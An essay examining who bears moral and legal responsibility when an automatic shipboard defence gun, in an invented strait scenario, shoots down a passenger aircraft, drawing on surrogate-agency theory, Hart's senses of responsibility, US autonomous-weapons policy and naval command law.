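# Computers as Agents of Military Commanders, and Who Is Responsible for Automated Defence Systems

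## What is the problem about computers, orders and responsibility?

Armed forces use computers for work that once needed an officer's order. An automatic defence system is a weapon that, once switched on, detects incoming threats and fires at them according to rules people set in advance. Warships carry such systems because a missile can leave the crew only seconds to respond, which is too little time to report to the captain and receive an order. Philosophers, lawyers and military writers disagree about what happens when one of these weapons fires, and above all about who is responsible if it fires at the wrong target.

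In an invented case, a warship is passing through a narrow strait after intelligence staff have warned of a missile attack. The captain switches the ship's defensive gun to automatic mode, in which it fires without a further human command. The gun's computer then compares every radar contact with its engagement criteria, the conditions of speed, height, course and identity that an object must meet before the gun fires. The manufacturer's programmers wrote the software, and naval staff ashore chose the values for the criteria, which the captain approved before the passage. A sailor at a console can halt the gun if he acts within a few seconds. Twenty minutes later, a small passenger aircraft with a dead identification radio descends fast towards the ship. All the ship's equipment is working properly. The aircraft meets the criteria, the sailor hesitates, and the gun fires, killing everyone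 on board the aircraft.

The captain decided that the gun should fire at anything that met certain conditions until he switched it off. This aircraft was far beyond the radar's range when he turned the switch, so he did not decide to fire at it in particular. The computer matched one contact with the conditions and released the gun. Somebody should answer for the deaths, but neither the captain's decision nor the computer's action makes it obvious who.

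The case raises three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the gun's computer acted for the captain. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computers with people who act for others, and on their view it did. The second is whether the captain gave the final order, the last human authorisation without which a weapon may not fire. If turning the switch was that order, he gave it twenty minutes early and without knowing the target; if it was not, nobody gave one. The third is how fixing the gun's responses in advance affected the captain's control. It might have put him more firmly in charge, because he approved the rule, or less so, because he never looked at the particular case. The answer to one question need not settle another. A gunnery officer who opens fire on his own initiative may be acting for the captain although the captain ordered nothing.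 A captain who personally orders a shot has kept the final order even if the gun's computer is mere equipment and acts for nobody.

The example resembles what at least one government has permitted. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vessels against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. It did not allow these weapons to select people as targets. That exclusion would not have saved the aircraft, because the gun selected a fast, descending contact rather than the people inside it.

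### Four senses of "responsible"

Some of the trouble comes from the word "responsibility", which has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in an essay that Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, dates to 1967. His example, which Johnson retells in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, is also a sea captain, who gets drunk every night of the voyage and loses his ship. The captain holds the winter storms responsible, but Hart calls the captain responsible in several senses: for the passengers' safety, for the loss of the ship, before the courts, and in the opinion of doctors who judged him sane.

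Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. The captain in the strait must bring his ship and crew home. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) uses the example of a ship's captain to argue that such a duty extends to the result, so trying to get everyone there safely is not enough to fulfil it. Such a strict duty favours the automatic setting, because firing late may lose the ship. But the captain's role also includes duties to people outside the ship. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that Pentagon policy expects a person to decide that a weapon will be used with appropriate care and within the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the strait, the captain's duties to his crew and to outsiders conflicted. The sailor also had a duty to watch his screen, and the staff ashore had a duty to choose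 sensible values.

Causal responsibility can belong to things as well as people, which is why Hart's drunkard can cite the storms. The gun's computer has it, as do the programmers, the staff officers and perhaps the pilot. The captain has it too, since there would have been no shot if he had not used the switch. Being causally responsible does not imply being at fault. As Johnson points out, a person who presses a button without knowing that it sets off a bomb has still caused the explosion. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, noticed that when a computer is involved, the person at fault can easily be different from the person who causes the harm. In the summary of her argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the person at fault for an error is typically a designer, while the person whose act brings about the harm is the user.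 If the staff ashore forgot that an airliner's identification radio can fail, they are at fault, even though they never touched the switch.

Liability responsibility determines who must pay, explain or face punishment. According to Joel Feinberg's analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is ordinarily liable for a harm only if his act caused it, the act was faulty, and the fault made that sort of harm likely. Suppose the captain leaves the gun on automatic after the missile warning has lapsed, and it hits a bystander. His fault made that harm likelier, so it meets the third condition. Now suppose his only fault was to skip an inspection of the ammunition feed, which made a jam likelier. The gun did not jam, so this fault had nothing to do with the deaths. Strict liability does not require fault. Under such a rule, the state could owe the families compensation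 even if nobody was to blame, and paying it would not settle what the captain ought to have done.

Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about them and to control one's conduct accordingly. The captain and the sailor both have it, though with only a few seconds to act, the sailor had little chance to use it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a computer could have it. Daniel Dennett thinks that a machine with beliefs about its own beliefs might qualify, but a radar-controlled gun is very far from being such a machine. J. W. Snapper accepted in 1985 that computers can choose deliberately, but denied that they are morally responsible, because they cannot take an attitude such as regret towards what they chose. According to a later edition of the same Stanford entry, most philosophers would not hold present computers morally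 responsible.

Gardner thought that Hart had tied responsibility too closely to blame and penalties. He argued that responsibility, in its basic form, is the ability to answer the question "Why did you do that?" with a justification or an excuse. The captain can answer that he expected missiles and was right to prepare for them, or admit that he was wrong and plead exhaustion. An investigator can print the computer's log, which will show the aircraft's speed, height and heading beside the criteria. On Gardner's account, the log shows what caused the shot but is not a justification or an excuse. Any reasons behind the shot belong to the people who chose the criteria, so the investigator would have to ask them.

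### Control and knowledge

Blame requires more than a duty and a causal link. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if they had enough control over the act and knew the relevant facts about it. The current version of the encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) divides the control condition into a causal connection with the outcome and a free choice to act.

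The captain chose freely to turn the switch, and for almost twenty minutes he could have turned it back. In the last seconds he could do nothing. Whether he controlled the shot therefore depends on which period one considers, and a critic of the captain will consider the twenty minutes. The sailor had control only in those last seconds, which is a weak basis for holding the sailor responsible for a death. The programmers had control years earlier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that designers of automated systems rarely see how their decisions affect people.

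It is harder to say whether the captain knew enough to be responsible. In a stock example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and ordinarily has an excuse. The captain knew what his switch did but not that this aircraft would come, and philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight must be. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief that harm of exactly the kind that occurred could follow. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only a more general belief, such as that someone might get hurt. Almost any captain who understands the gun has that general belief, but one who worried about hitting friendly fighters and never thought of airliners might not meet Zimmerman and Vargas's requirement.

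Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant later. If the captain threw away, unread, a notice that the gun can mistake descending airliners for missiles, most philosophers would trace his blame for a later mistake to that act. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen go further and argue that he is to blame for discarding the notice only if he knew at the time that discarding it was wrong. People seldom do wrong so knowingly, so this argument could excuse nearly everybody, whether or not computers are involved. Their opponents point to cases of forgetting. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she was not thinking of the allergy at the time. A captain who read the notice and forgot it is in the same position. The opponents' view seems more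 workable for a naval inquiry, because a navy that trains its captains expects them to remember.

### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers describe the human role in firing a weapon as a place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each firing. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the firing. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to human-supervised weapons. It adds "out of the loop" for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The captain's gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop, the hesitating sailor. Had the captain left it in manual, the gun would have waited for approval. The people on the aircraft would probably have lived, but in a real missile attack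 the approval might have come too late.

These labels depend on how a crew operates a weapon as well as how engineers built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop.

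US policy does not require a human in the loop either, although a four-star general said in 2021 that it did. CSIS replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service takes to cover decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, but not manual control of it. By that standard, the captain may have exercised enough judgment when he turned the switch. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive drops "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon system. In 2026, Just Security reported that the White House had told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

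Weapons also differ in where their behaviour comes from. The gun in the strait follows fixed rules that people wrote and an inquiry can read, and it would fire on the same contact again tomorrow. Engineers can instead let a program adjust itself to thousands of recorded examples until it separates missiles from airliners well enough. In that case, nobody wrote the rule that picked out the aircraft, and perhaps nobody can state it. Powers, who wrote with Johnson on surrogates, describes computers that learn and so expand on the abilities their original programs gave them.

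The difference between fixed rules and learned behaviour mainly affects what a captain can know beforehand. He can, at least in principle, find out what a gun with fixed rules will fire at. With learned behaviour he has to rely on tests, which sample only some of the situations a ship will meet, and if the program goes on learning at sea, the old tests may no longer describe it. For that reason the Pentagon requires new testing whenever machine learning changes how a weapon operates, according to the Congressional Research Service. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines beyond their makers' control create a responsibility gap, in which a harm calls for blame but nobody is fit to bear it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that no such gap need follow. Fixed rules do not remove the difficulty either, since the captain's gun worked exactly as its designers intended.

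### From computer ethics to autonomous weapons

The philosophical debate began outside the military. James Moor asked in 1979 whether there are decisions that computers should never make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that this should be judged case by case on evidence of the computer's competence, except that people should keep the choice of their basic goals and values. William Bechtel argued in 1985 that computers could bear responsibility for their own decisions, while humans would answer for preparing them to do so. John Ladd insisted in 1989 that people must be able to take back control wherever a computer's error could be disastrous, and Nissenbaum in 1994 listed the habit of blaming the computer as one of the barriers to accountability. In 1999 Arthur Kuflik wrote of oversight responsibility, the duty to keep checking whether a person or machine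 trusted with a task still deserves that trust. He distinguished the power to override a computer in an individual case from the power to review its record periodically. This distinction matters a good deal when an individual case lasts only four seconds. The accident these writers knew best involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled medical radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

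In the following decades, much of the discussion turned to weapons. The Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, and states began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014. The older worry about delegation remains. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Its task is to build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them across the US military.

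## Can a computer act as a commander's agent?

Philosophers who asked whether a computer could be a moral agent used to begin with personhood. They held that a computer would qualify if it had something like human intelligence, rationality or consciousness, so the debate about agency soon became a debate about minds. Johnson and Powers start instead with people who act for others. A stockbroker who sells shares because the client wants to sell them is an agent, even though the broker's own wishes about the shares hardly matter.

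### The argument from human surrogates

Johnson and Powers distinguish two ways of being a moral agent. Usually a person pursues his own desires, within moral limits on what he may do to others. A surrogate agent, such as a stockbroker, a lawyer or a performer's manager, takes on a role and pursues a client's desires within it. The surrogate's personal interest is in doing the job properly. Role morality is the set of duties that comes with the job, and it can differ from ordinary morality. For example, a defence lawyer has to keep a client's confession secret, while a neighbour who overheard it probably ought to report it.

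A client who hires a surrogate authorises a range of activities aimed at some outcome, supplies information and expects the surrogate to stay within certain limits. Someone who puts a computer program into operation does much the same. If these features, which do not include consciousness, make the broker a surrogate, then the program seems to be one too.

Johnson and Powers think manufactured things in general have a kind of intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something or directed at it, as a fear of spiders is directed at spiders. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, gives the example of a shovel. Its designer had to shape the handle for a human hand, and a shovel whose handle does not fit is a bad shovel. It could not be bad in that way unless it was meant for hands. In the same sense, a program can be directed at a client's ends without knowing or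 wanting anything. This is Johnson and Powers' reply to the objection that a program cannot pursue anything because it does not care about the outcome.

The analogy is weaker for information. Johnson and Powers say that human surrogates often have a duty to gather information and keep it up to date, whereas the quality of a computer's information is limited by its program and the person it serves. A broker who relied on last month's prices would be negligent, but if the gun in the strait relied on last month's list of airline routes, the staff who failed to send a new one would be negligent.

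A client can sue a surrogate who was careless or exceeded his authority. Johnson and Powers infer that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computers too, perhaps before putting the computers into operation. This is sensible, but the people who build, test and set up a computer would have to do the work of meeting those standards, whereas a human surrogate such as a broker has to meet them himself.

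It is unclear how much the argument was meant to prove. Van den Hoven and Weckert, who edited the book in which the chapter appeared, *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (2008), understood it to argue that computer systems can be moral agents and to leave open whether they can be morally responsible. But Powers wrote five years later that he and Johnson had never claimed that computers are genuine moral agents. He said they had applied the concept of surrogate agency to programs such as tax-preparation software and search engines.

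These descriptions conflict less if "moral agent" has a weak sense. In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson distinguished agents comparable to human moral agents from agents in a weaker sense, which are people or machines that perform a task for somebody and whose behaviour has moral consequences. She referred readers there to the surrogate chapter. A gun that shoots down an aircraft while defending a captain's ship is an agent in this weaker sense, but it would take a separate argument to show that the gun is comparable to a human moral agent.

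### Replacing the gun's computer with a lieutenant

Applying the surrogate model to military command extends it well beyond tax returns and share sales, but most of its parts have counterparts on a warship. The captain is the principal, and he wants his ship to survive. He puts the gun's computer into operation for that purpose, the radar supplies information, and the engagement criteria set the limits. One difference is that a client can choose and dismiss a lawyer, and the lawyer can decline the case, whereas a captain mostly takes the officers and guns that the navy sends him.

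The best human comparison is therefore a junior officer. Suppose that the captain had left the gun in manual and put a lieutenant in charge of it, with the same radar picture and the same list of conditions. The lieutenant understands that the list is there because the captain wants to stop missiles, and he might notice that this contact is on an airline route and descending as a small aircraft with radio trouble would. The computer has only the list, so it will treat the aircraft like a missile unless somebody adds a condition that distinguishes the two.

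The lieutenant can also question the order. Before the ship enters the strait, he can ask the captain what to do about civil aircraft. Engineers can automate part of this job, for example with a warning that appears when two sensors disagree about a contact. But the warning will cover only the conflicts they anticipated, and the captain will never learn from it that his plan is bad.

A subordinate's refusal to obey a criminal order is harder for a computer to imitate. If the captain adjusts the criteria so that the gun will fire on lifeboats, a decent lieutenant refuses, as the law requires. The computer compares the lifeboats with the criteria and fires. An engineer could have saved the survivors by programming the gun never to fire at small, slow objects on the surface, but would have needed to think of the case beforehand. The lieutenant can recognise the order as criminal even if his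 training never covered lifeboats.

Built-in limits have an advantage over a lieutenant's good character. Desai and Riedl (2026) use the law of agency to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, but look for remedies in software engineering rather than in rules written for humans, especially in client-server architectures, where one program must request a service from another. In their view, such designs address several of these problems, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. A cruder example is a steel stop on a gun's mounting, which prevents the gun from turning towards the harbour even if a frightened lieutenant forgets his promise not to fire that way.

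Finally, a court martial can punish the lieutenant. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), mentions that fear of sanctions and hope of rewards can guide people, and that this is one reason philosophers have reserved responsibility for them. The navy can rewrite the gun's software or scrap the gun, which may protect the next aircraft but does not punish the gun.

A surrogate needs very little understanding and no capacity to refuse if its task is narrow enough. Suppose an investor leaves instructions to sell some shares if the price falls below $40. A clerk or a computer can carry out the instruction without understanding the investor's reasons, and in either case the sale is on the investor's behalf.

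Role morality requires more than acting on someone's behalf. A lawyer's role is a moral one partly because there are things she must not do for a client, such as forging a document, and she must keep to those limits even when the client objects. The gun also has limits, but other people set them, and it cannot keep to them against those people's wishes. The comparison with a lawyer therefore gives good support to the claim that the gun acts for the captain, but much weaker support to the claim that role morality applies to it.

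Johnson and Powers might answer that the lieutenant also got his limits from other people, namely his parents and instructors. That is true, and a designer can give a gun any limit she can state in advance. But the lieutenant, unlike a gun with fixed rules, can extend his limits to a case his instructors left out. This difference matters because the deaths in the strait came from a case that everyone had left out.

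According to Harman, who reviewed the book, Johnson and Powers consider both incompetence and intentional wrongdoing by computers. A dishonest broker steals because he has ends of his own, and a lieutenant could likewise betray his captain to protect his career. A gun with fixed rules has no interests of its own, so it cannot betray the captain, although somebody who tampered with its software could.

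Incompetence is more relevant to the strait, where the gun's competence depends on how one describes its task. It performed perfectly if the task was to fire at whatever met the criteria, but it failed if the task was to protect the ship from missiles without killing passers-by. A lieutenant could not excuse himself by saying that he had only matched contacts against a list, because he is supposed to know what the list is for.

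### Moral agents with and without minds

Some philosophers have tried to settle the matter by asking whether a computer is itself a moral agent. Johnson thinks it is not. On the standard account of action that Johnson uses, an agent has an internal mental state that causes its outward behaviour, and that behaviour has an effect on someone it can harm or help. The gun meets most of these conditions, since an internal state of its computer causes it to fire and the people on the aircraft die. But the computer has no mental states, and in particular no "intending to act".

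Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires. Both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach. Only John shoots. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and that the difference comes from their freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality and accountability make no sense without it.

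Some computers behave unpredictably, and one could argue that this makes them free in the way humans are. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability is like a human's in the respect that matters morally. This seems right, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because it leaves the possibility open. Many philosophers would also reject her starting point, because they think a person can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determined everything the person did. These objections help the case for a future machine more than the case for the gun in the strait, which follows fixed rules and does not appear free.

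Johnson calls computers moral entities rather than morally neutral objects, meaning that people designed them to behave in certain ways and that this behaviour makes a moral difference. If soldiers bury a landmine and it kills a child many years later, nobody meant to kill that child. But the mine differs from a falling rock because its designer made it to explode under pressure and the soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson says that the designer, the user and the artefact acted together, and that all three should be open to moral evaluation.

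She thinks the same holds for a program that learns. Her example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and improves its methods as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. In her view, their not knowing shows only that they took a risk. For the captain, that would mean he is just as closely connected with the shot when the gun's behaviour is learned, and that he has to consider the risk of learned behaviour before he turns the switch.

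The staff ashore are hard to place in Johnson's account because they chose the values for the criteria, which makes them partly designers of the gun's behaviour and partly users of the gun. Saying that everyone acted together also does not identify who did what wrong, but it does stop an inquiry from examining only the machine.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, which Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders published in 2004, defines agents much more broadly, as things that interact with their surroundings, can change their state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which they do so. Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. Van den Hoven and Weckert summarise Floridi as saying that computers can be ethical agents once we separate moral agency from moral responsibility. People could then repair,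 isolate or delete a harmful program without blaming it.

The gun in the strait probably does not meet this definition, because its rules stay the same. A gun that kept learning at sea could meet it, but the captain's position would hardly change. The "moral agent" beside him could not answer for anything, and the families would still want to know which people were responsible. Johnson and Miller (2008) replied to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. According to Powers, they rejected the attempt to separate computers from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them. That objection seems particularly strong for weapons. A navy commissions a gun, tests it and sends it to sea, so a definition that leaves out the navy will not help to explain a shooting.

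In 2013 Powers moved away from his joint work with Johnson and argued that some future computers could be genuine moral agents, because they could have reasons of their own. He distinguishes external intentionality, which maps, sentences and shovels have because people put it there, from internal intentionality, which belongs to states such as beliefs and plans. He defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit someone whose harm matters morally. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call a computer a moral agent if it represented that Jones was at a certain place and was to be killed, and these states caused it to kill him, but not if an electrical surge had caused the killing.

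The obvious objection is that a computer contains circuits and code but no reasons. Powers replies that a surgeon will not find reasons in a brain either. We explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and we know other people's beliefs only from what they say and do. He adds that he can think of no evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it. This argument proves too much, because it applies equally to a thermostat, and our lack of direct evidence about a thermostat's inner life is a poor reason to suppose that it has one.

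The gun fails Powers's own test, which is that an agent must represent the people it affects if they are to figure in its reasons. The gun's computer represents an object with a certain speed, height and course, but it does not represent any passengers. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, was willing to say that a chess program intends to beat its opponent. In his sense the gun may intend to hit its target, but it does not follow that the gun intended to harm anyone.

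Stahl reaches a similar result from his definition of information as data with meaning. The radar supplies the figures for the aircraft's descent. The possibility that they describe a pilot in difficulty is information, and recognising it requires knowing what pilots are and why they might descend quickly. Stahl, writing in 2004, holds that computers in their current form do not grasp this kind of meaning. He also discusses the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. A machine passes if people who question it about morality cannot tell it from a human being more often than chance. A machine that passed might still be no better at interpreting a radar contact, so the test is not much use to a captain.

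Stahl cites Bechtel, who was willing to hold computers responsible, for the suggestion that humans may no longer be able to meet ethical expectations that computers could meet. This is somewhat plausible in the case of the strait, where the sailor hesitated and a better machine might have spared the aircraft. Better performance would be a reason to buy the machine, but it would not make the machine answerable for what it does. Part of the difference is that, as Snapper points out, computers cannot feel regret. A gun that has shot down an airliner is ready to do it again a minute later, but a lieutenant who has done so will think about it for the rest of his life and want to know what he should have done.

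Sailors will probably keep saying that the gun "decided" to fire. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* discusses Johnson's view that machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense but only humans have moral autonomy. The paper argues that the word "autonomy" does not, at least for now, apply to the design of artificial systems, though it may plausibly apply to how we describe them. That seems a fair account of the sailors' language, which can be useful on the bridge but gives an inquiry no evidence about who is to blame.

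### What the law means by an agent

Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, describes a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents. The gun cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person and cannot consent. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw.

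The label "agent" matters because a principal answers for what an agent does with the principal's authority. Similarly, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The agent is usually liable for his own wrongs too. But if a delivery driver abandons the route to visit a friend and runs someone over, the employer may escape liability because the driver was no longer doing the employer's business.

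The user of an instrument, such as a gun, does not have this defence, because an instrument cannot act for purposes of its own. Treating the computer as a legal agent could therefore leave the victims worse off, since it would give the principal a new defence and add a wrongdoer with no money. The families might do better if the law kept treating the computer as an instrument, although suing a state over its navy's conduct is difficult for other reasons.

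*The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992) says that people ultimately look for the human responsible for a machine's misbehaviour. It describes a dispute over a cash machine in which a Ms Judd produced a letter from her employer showing that she had been at her office on the afternoons in question. The judge believed her rather than the computer and awarded her $800.

Agency law also raises doubt about who the principal is. In *Nicholson v Mounsey*, an English case of 1812, a sloop of war ran down another vessel while the lieutenant was in charge of the deck. The court held that the sloop's captain was not liable, partly because he had not appointed the lieutenant. Both men served the Crown. By that reasoning, a gun that counted as an agent would be the navy's agent, with the captain as its supervisor.

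The surrogate model allows for this, since a lawyer may act for several clients at once, but having several principals makes the claim that the gun acts for the captain less informative than it sounds. The captain wanted his own ship protected, while the staff ashore chose values to protect the whole fleet. If those values suited most ships but were wrong for a captain in a strait full of light aircraft, the gun served the staff's interests and harmed the captain's. A lieutenant in the gun's place could have told the captain that the fleet's instructions did not suit his situation.

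There is also a more ordinary agency relationship, between the designer of a computer system and the client. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Deborah Johnson and John Mulvey proposed a fiduciary model of this relationship in 1995. A fiduciary is someone with special expertise whom another person trusts to help with decisions, as a patient trusts a doctor. On this model, the programmers owe the navy honest advice about what the gun can and cannot distinguish. The programmers fit the description of a surrogate far better than their product does, because they can be negligent and can be sued.

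### Surrogate or tool?

If the law can treat computers as instruments, philosophers may not need the concept of a surrogate. A tool can work while no one is attending to it. A mousetrap works in its owner's absence, and Johnson's landmine explodes long after the soldiers have gone home. The gun, unlike a hammer, picks out one contact among many while the captain is attending to something else, but working unattended does not stop it from being a tool.

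To test the difference between a surrogate and a tool, suppose that a sailor takes the machine's place, and the captain orders him to fire at every contact that meets the conditions on a card and to consider nothing else. The sailor obeys, and the aircraft is lost. He is certainly a surrogate, but the captain approved the same conditions and ran the same risk as he did with the gun. The difference is that an inquiry can now question a second person, who perhaps should have disobeyed. The captain's own responsibility does not seem to depend on whether he used a surrogate or a tool.

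The surrogate model is more useful before anything goes wrong. A captain who thinks of the gun as equipment will ask whether it works, but one who thinks of it as a new officer will ask what it has authority to do, what information it has, how old that information is, and what it will do when its instructions don't fit the situation. Those questions could have saved the aircraft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions H. C. Thompson's related 1999 proposal that computers should go through training, certification and assessment because people do so before taking on responsibility. A navy could do all this for a gun without believing that it was anybody's agent, but people forget to do it for tools, and thinking of the gun as an officer can help them remember.

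Describing a computer as an agent can also obscure human responsibility. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn warned in 1992 that when designers make a computer interact with its users as if it were human, they create the illusion of an intermediary agent, and people find it easier to blame the machine. John Ladd called this the illusion that we have "delegated" or "abdicated" our power to decide. According to the encyclopedia, the illusion is especially strong when a system both makes a decision and acts on it without human oversight. A gun in automatic mode comes very close to that, because the sailor has only a few seconds to intervene. After a disaster, people who thought of the gun as acting for them could easily blame it for what happened.

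Calling a gun with fixed rules a "tool", then, explains everything about responsibility that calling it a "surrogate" does, as long as we remember the people who designed it and set it up. "Surrogate" is more helpful when a machine has latitude, for example if the captain can tell it to protect the convoy and it works out how. He would then need to know how it interprets such an instruction, as he would with a new lieutenant. But the machine's latitude would show only that he had left more to it, not that it could answer for the result.

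### What the captain can and cannot disown

The surrogate claim does at least establish that the captain cannot disown the shot in the strait as he could disown a lightning strike, or as he might disown a shot by a mutineer. He put the gun into operation for a purpose, and it fired for that purpose within the limits he had approved.

Whether the captain is to blame is a separate question from whether the computer acted on his behalf. Suppose that the investor's shares fall below $40 for a moment because of a faulty price feed, and the computer sells them. It sold them on the investor's behalf, and the loss may well be his, but he need not have done anything foolish. Similarly, the captain may owe the families an account of the deaths without having been at fault. Whether he was at fault depends on what he knew about air traffic in the strait and what the staff ashore had told him.

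Johnson and Powers ask whether acting for a client absolves a surrogate of moral responsibility. It usually does not absolve human surrogates. A lawyer who helps a client hide stolen money is guilty along with the client, and each can be fully to blame. The question has little point for a computer, because there is nobody to absolve. It would be a mistake to reduce the captain's blame by assigning part of it to the gun. The programmers and the staff ashore may deserve blame, but the comparison with surrogates does not show how much. It also cannot rule out that nobody deserves blame, as Robert Sparrow argued about some autonomous weapons.

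It also does not show that the captain gave the final order, or that he was right to hand over the task. Moor asks which decisions computers should have the power to make, and Kuflik demands that someone keep checking the computer's performance. Both points apply whether the computer is a surrogate or a tool.

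## Who keeps the final order in a chain of command?

Command authority is the lawful power to give orders and commit forces. A captain's superiors lend him his authority to fire. A government decides whether its forces may fight, and a defence minister or senior commander passes part of that authority to a fleet commander, who passes part of it to each ship's captain. The captain passes part of it to the weapons officer and the sailors at the consoles. Each superior can attach conditions to what he passes on, and nobody can pass on more than he has. If the fleet commander has forbidden the captain to fire at anything over land, the captain cannot give a lieutenant permission to do so.

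### Delegating authority and keeping responsibility

A superior who delegates a decision to a subordinate remains responsible for the result. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *The Commanding Officer* makes a Navy captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" unless a competent authority or another regulation relieves him of it. He may let subordinates carry out the details, but under *32 C.F.R. § 700.802 Responsibility* this "shall in no way relieve the commanding officer of his or her continued responsibility". US Army commanders can also delegate authority but not responsibility. A subordinate who misuses delegated authority answers to the commander, who answers to his own superiors for the same misuse.

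Filler gives the example of a captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy removes her although she was not on the bridge, because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) describes a similar case on the destroyer USS Fitzgerald in June 2017. The captain and his deputy had gone to bed while the ship crossed busy shipping lanes near Japan. Two officers on the bridge misidentified a merchant ship, decided not to change course, and saw the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors. The officer in charge had broken navy procedure by not calling the captain. The navy still removed the captain and brought charges against him, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their substance.

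Pyle, a navy lawyer, asks whether it would have mattered if an automated steering system had made the same mistake after the captain left it on and went to bed, as regulations allowed. She thinks the captain should still be responsible. Officers can be tired, distracted or disobedient, while a machine does what its programmers built it to do. She argues that captains who already answer for unpredictable people have little reason to complain about answering for machines, which are predictable.

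A machine's predictability does help a captain, but only if he knows how the machine will behave. He trains his officers and watches them for months, and he can tell one he doubts to wake him for everything. But he may have had no say in the software, and Pyle acknowledges that critics could raise this objection. Absolute responsibility makes most sense as a rule about the job. A captain who knows before the voyage that the navy will accept no excuse has a strong reason to find out what the steering system does when it meets three ships at once. But because the rule applies to careful and careless captains alike, holding a captain responsible under it is poor evidence that he did anything wrong.

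### What the superior knows and can still stop

The superior's role in a shot depends on the form of the final order. When explicit permission is required, the gunnery officer reports a contact, asks to fire, and waits. The captain knows about the contact, or at least what his crew has told him, and he can prevent the shot by refusing or not replying. The National Academies, writing about unmanned vehicles, call the same arrangement between a machine and its operator "management by consent." Requiring permission guarantees that somebody considers the target, but not that he considers it well. A captain below deck who hears "hostile aircraft, descending," for example, is mostly approving his crew's description.

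Under command by negation, the subordinate announces what he is about to do and does it unless the superior forbids it. This suits a fleet whose ships are far apart, because a captain who had to wait for an answer might lose the chance to act. If the message reaches the superior, he knows what the subordinate intends and can stop the action before it starts. If he stays silent, he may have agreed or he may have been asleep. This ambiguity matters less because, even if he was asleep, the final order came from the subordinate, a person who had the authority to go ahead and decided to use it.

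A machine with a human on the loop works similarly. The National Academies call this "management by exemption". But if the operator is asleep, no person has decided anything about the target.

A standing order fixes the response to a type of event until somebody cancels the order. Rules of engagement set out when and against whom troops may use force, and they mostly permit or forbid firing rather than command it. Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), counts such rules among a commander's ordinary means of control. Others are limits on where and when a unit may operate, areas that nobody may attack, and a requirement that a more senior officer approve any attack likely to harm many civilians. The superior who writes these instructions knows what kind of event to expect but not which event will come. He can change them at any time before the event, but he may hear about it only afterwards.

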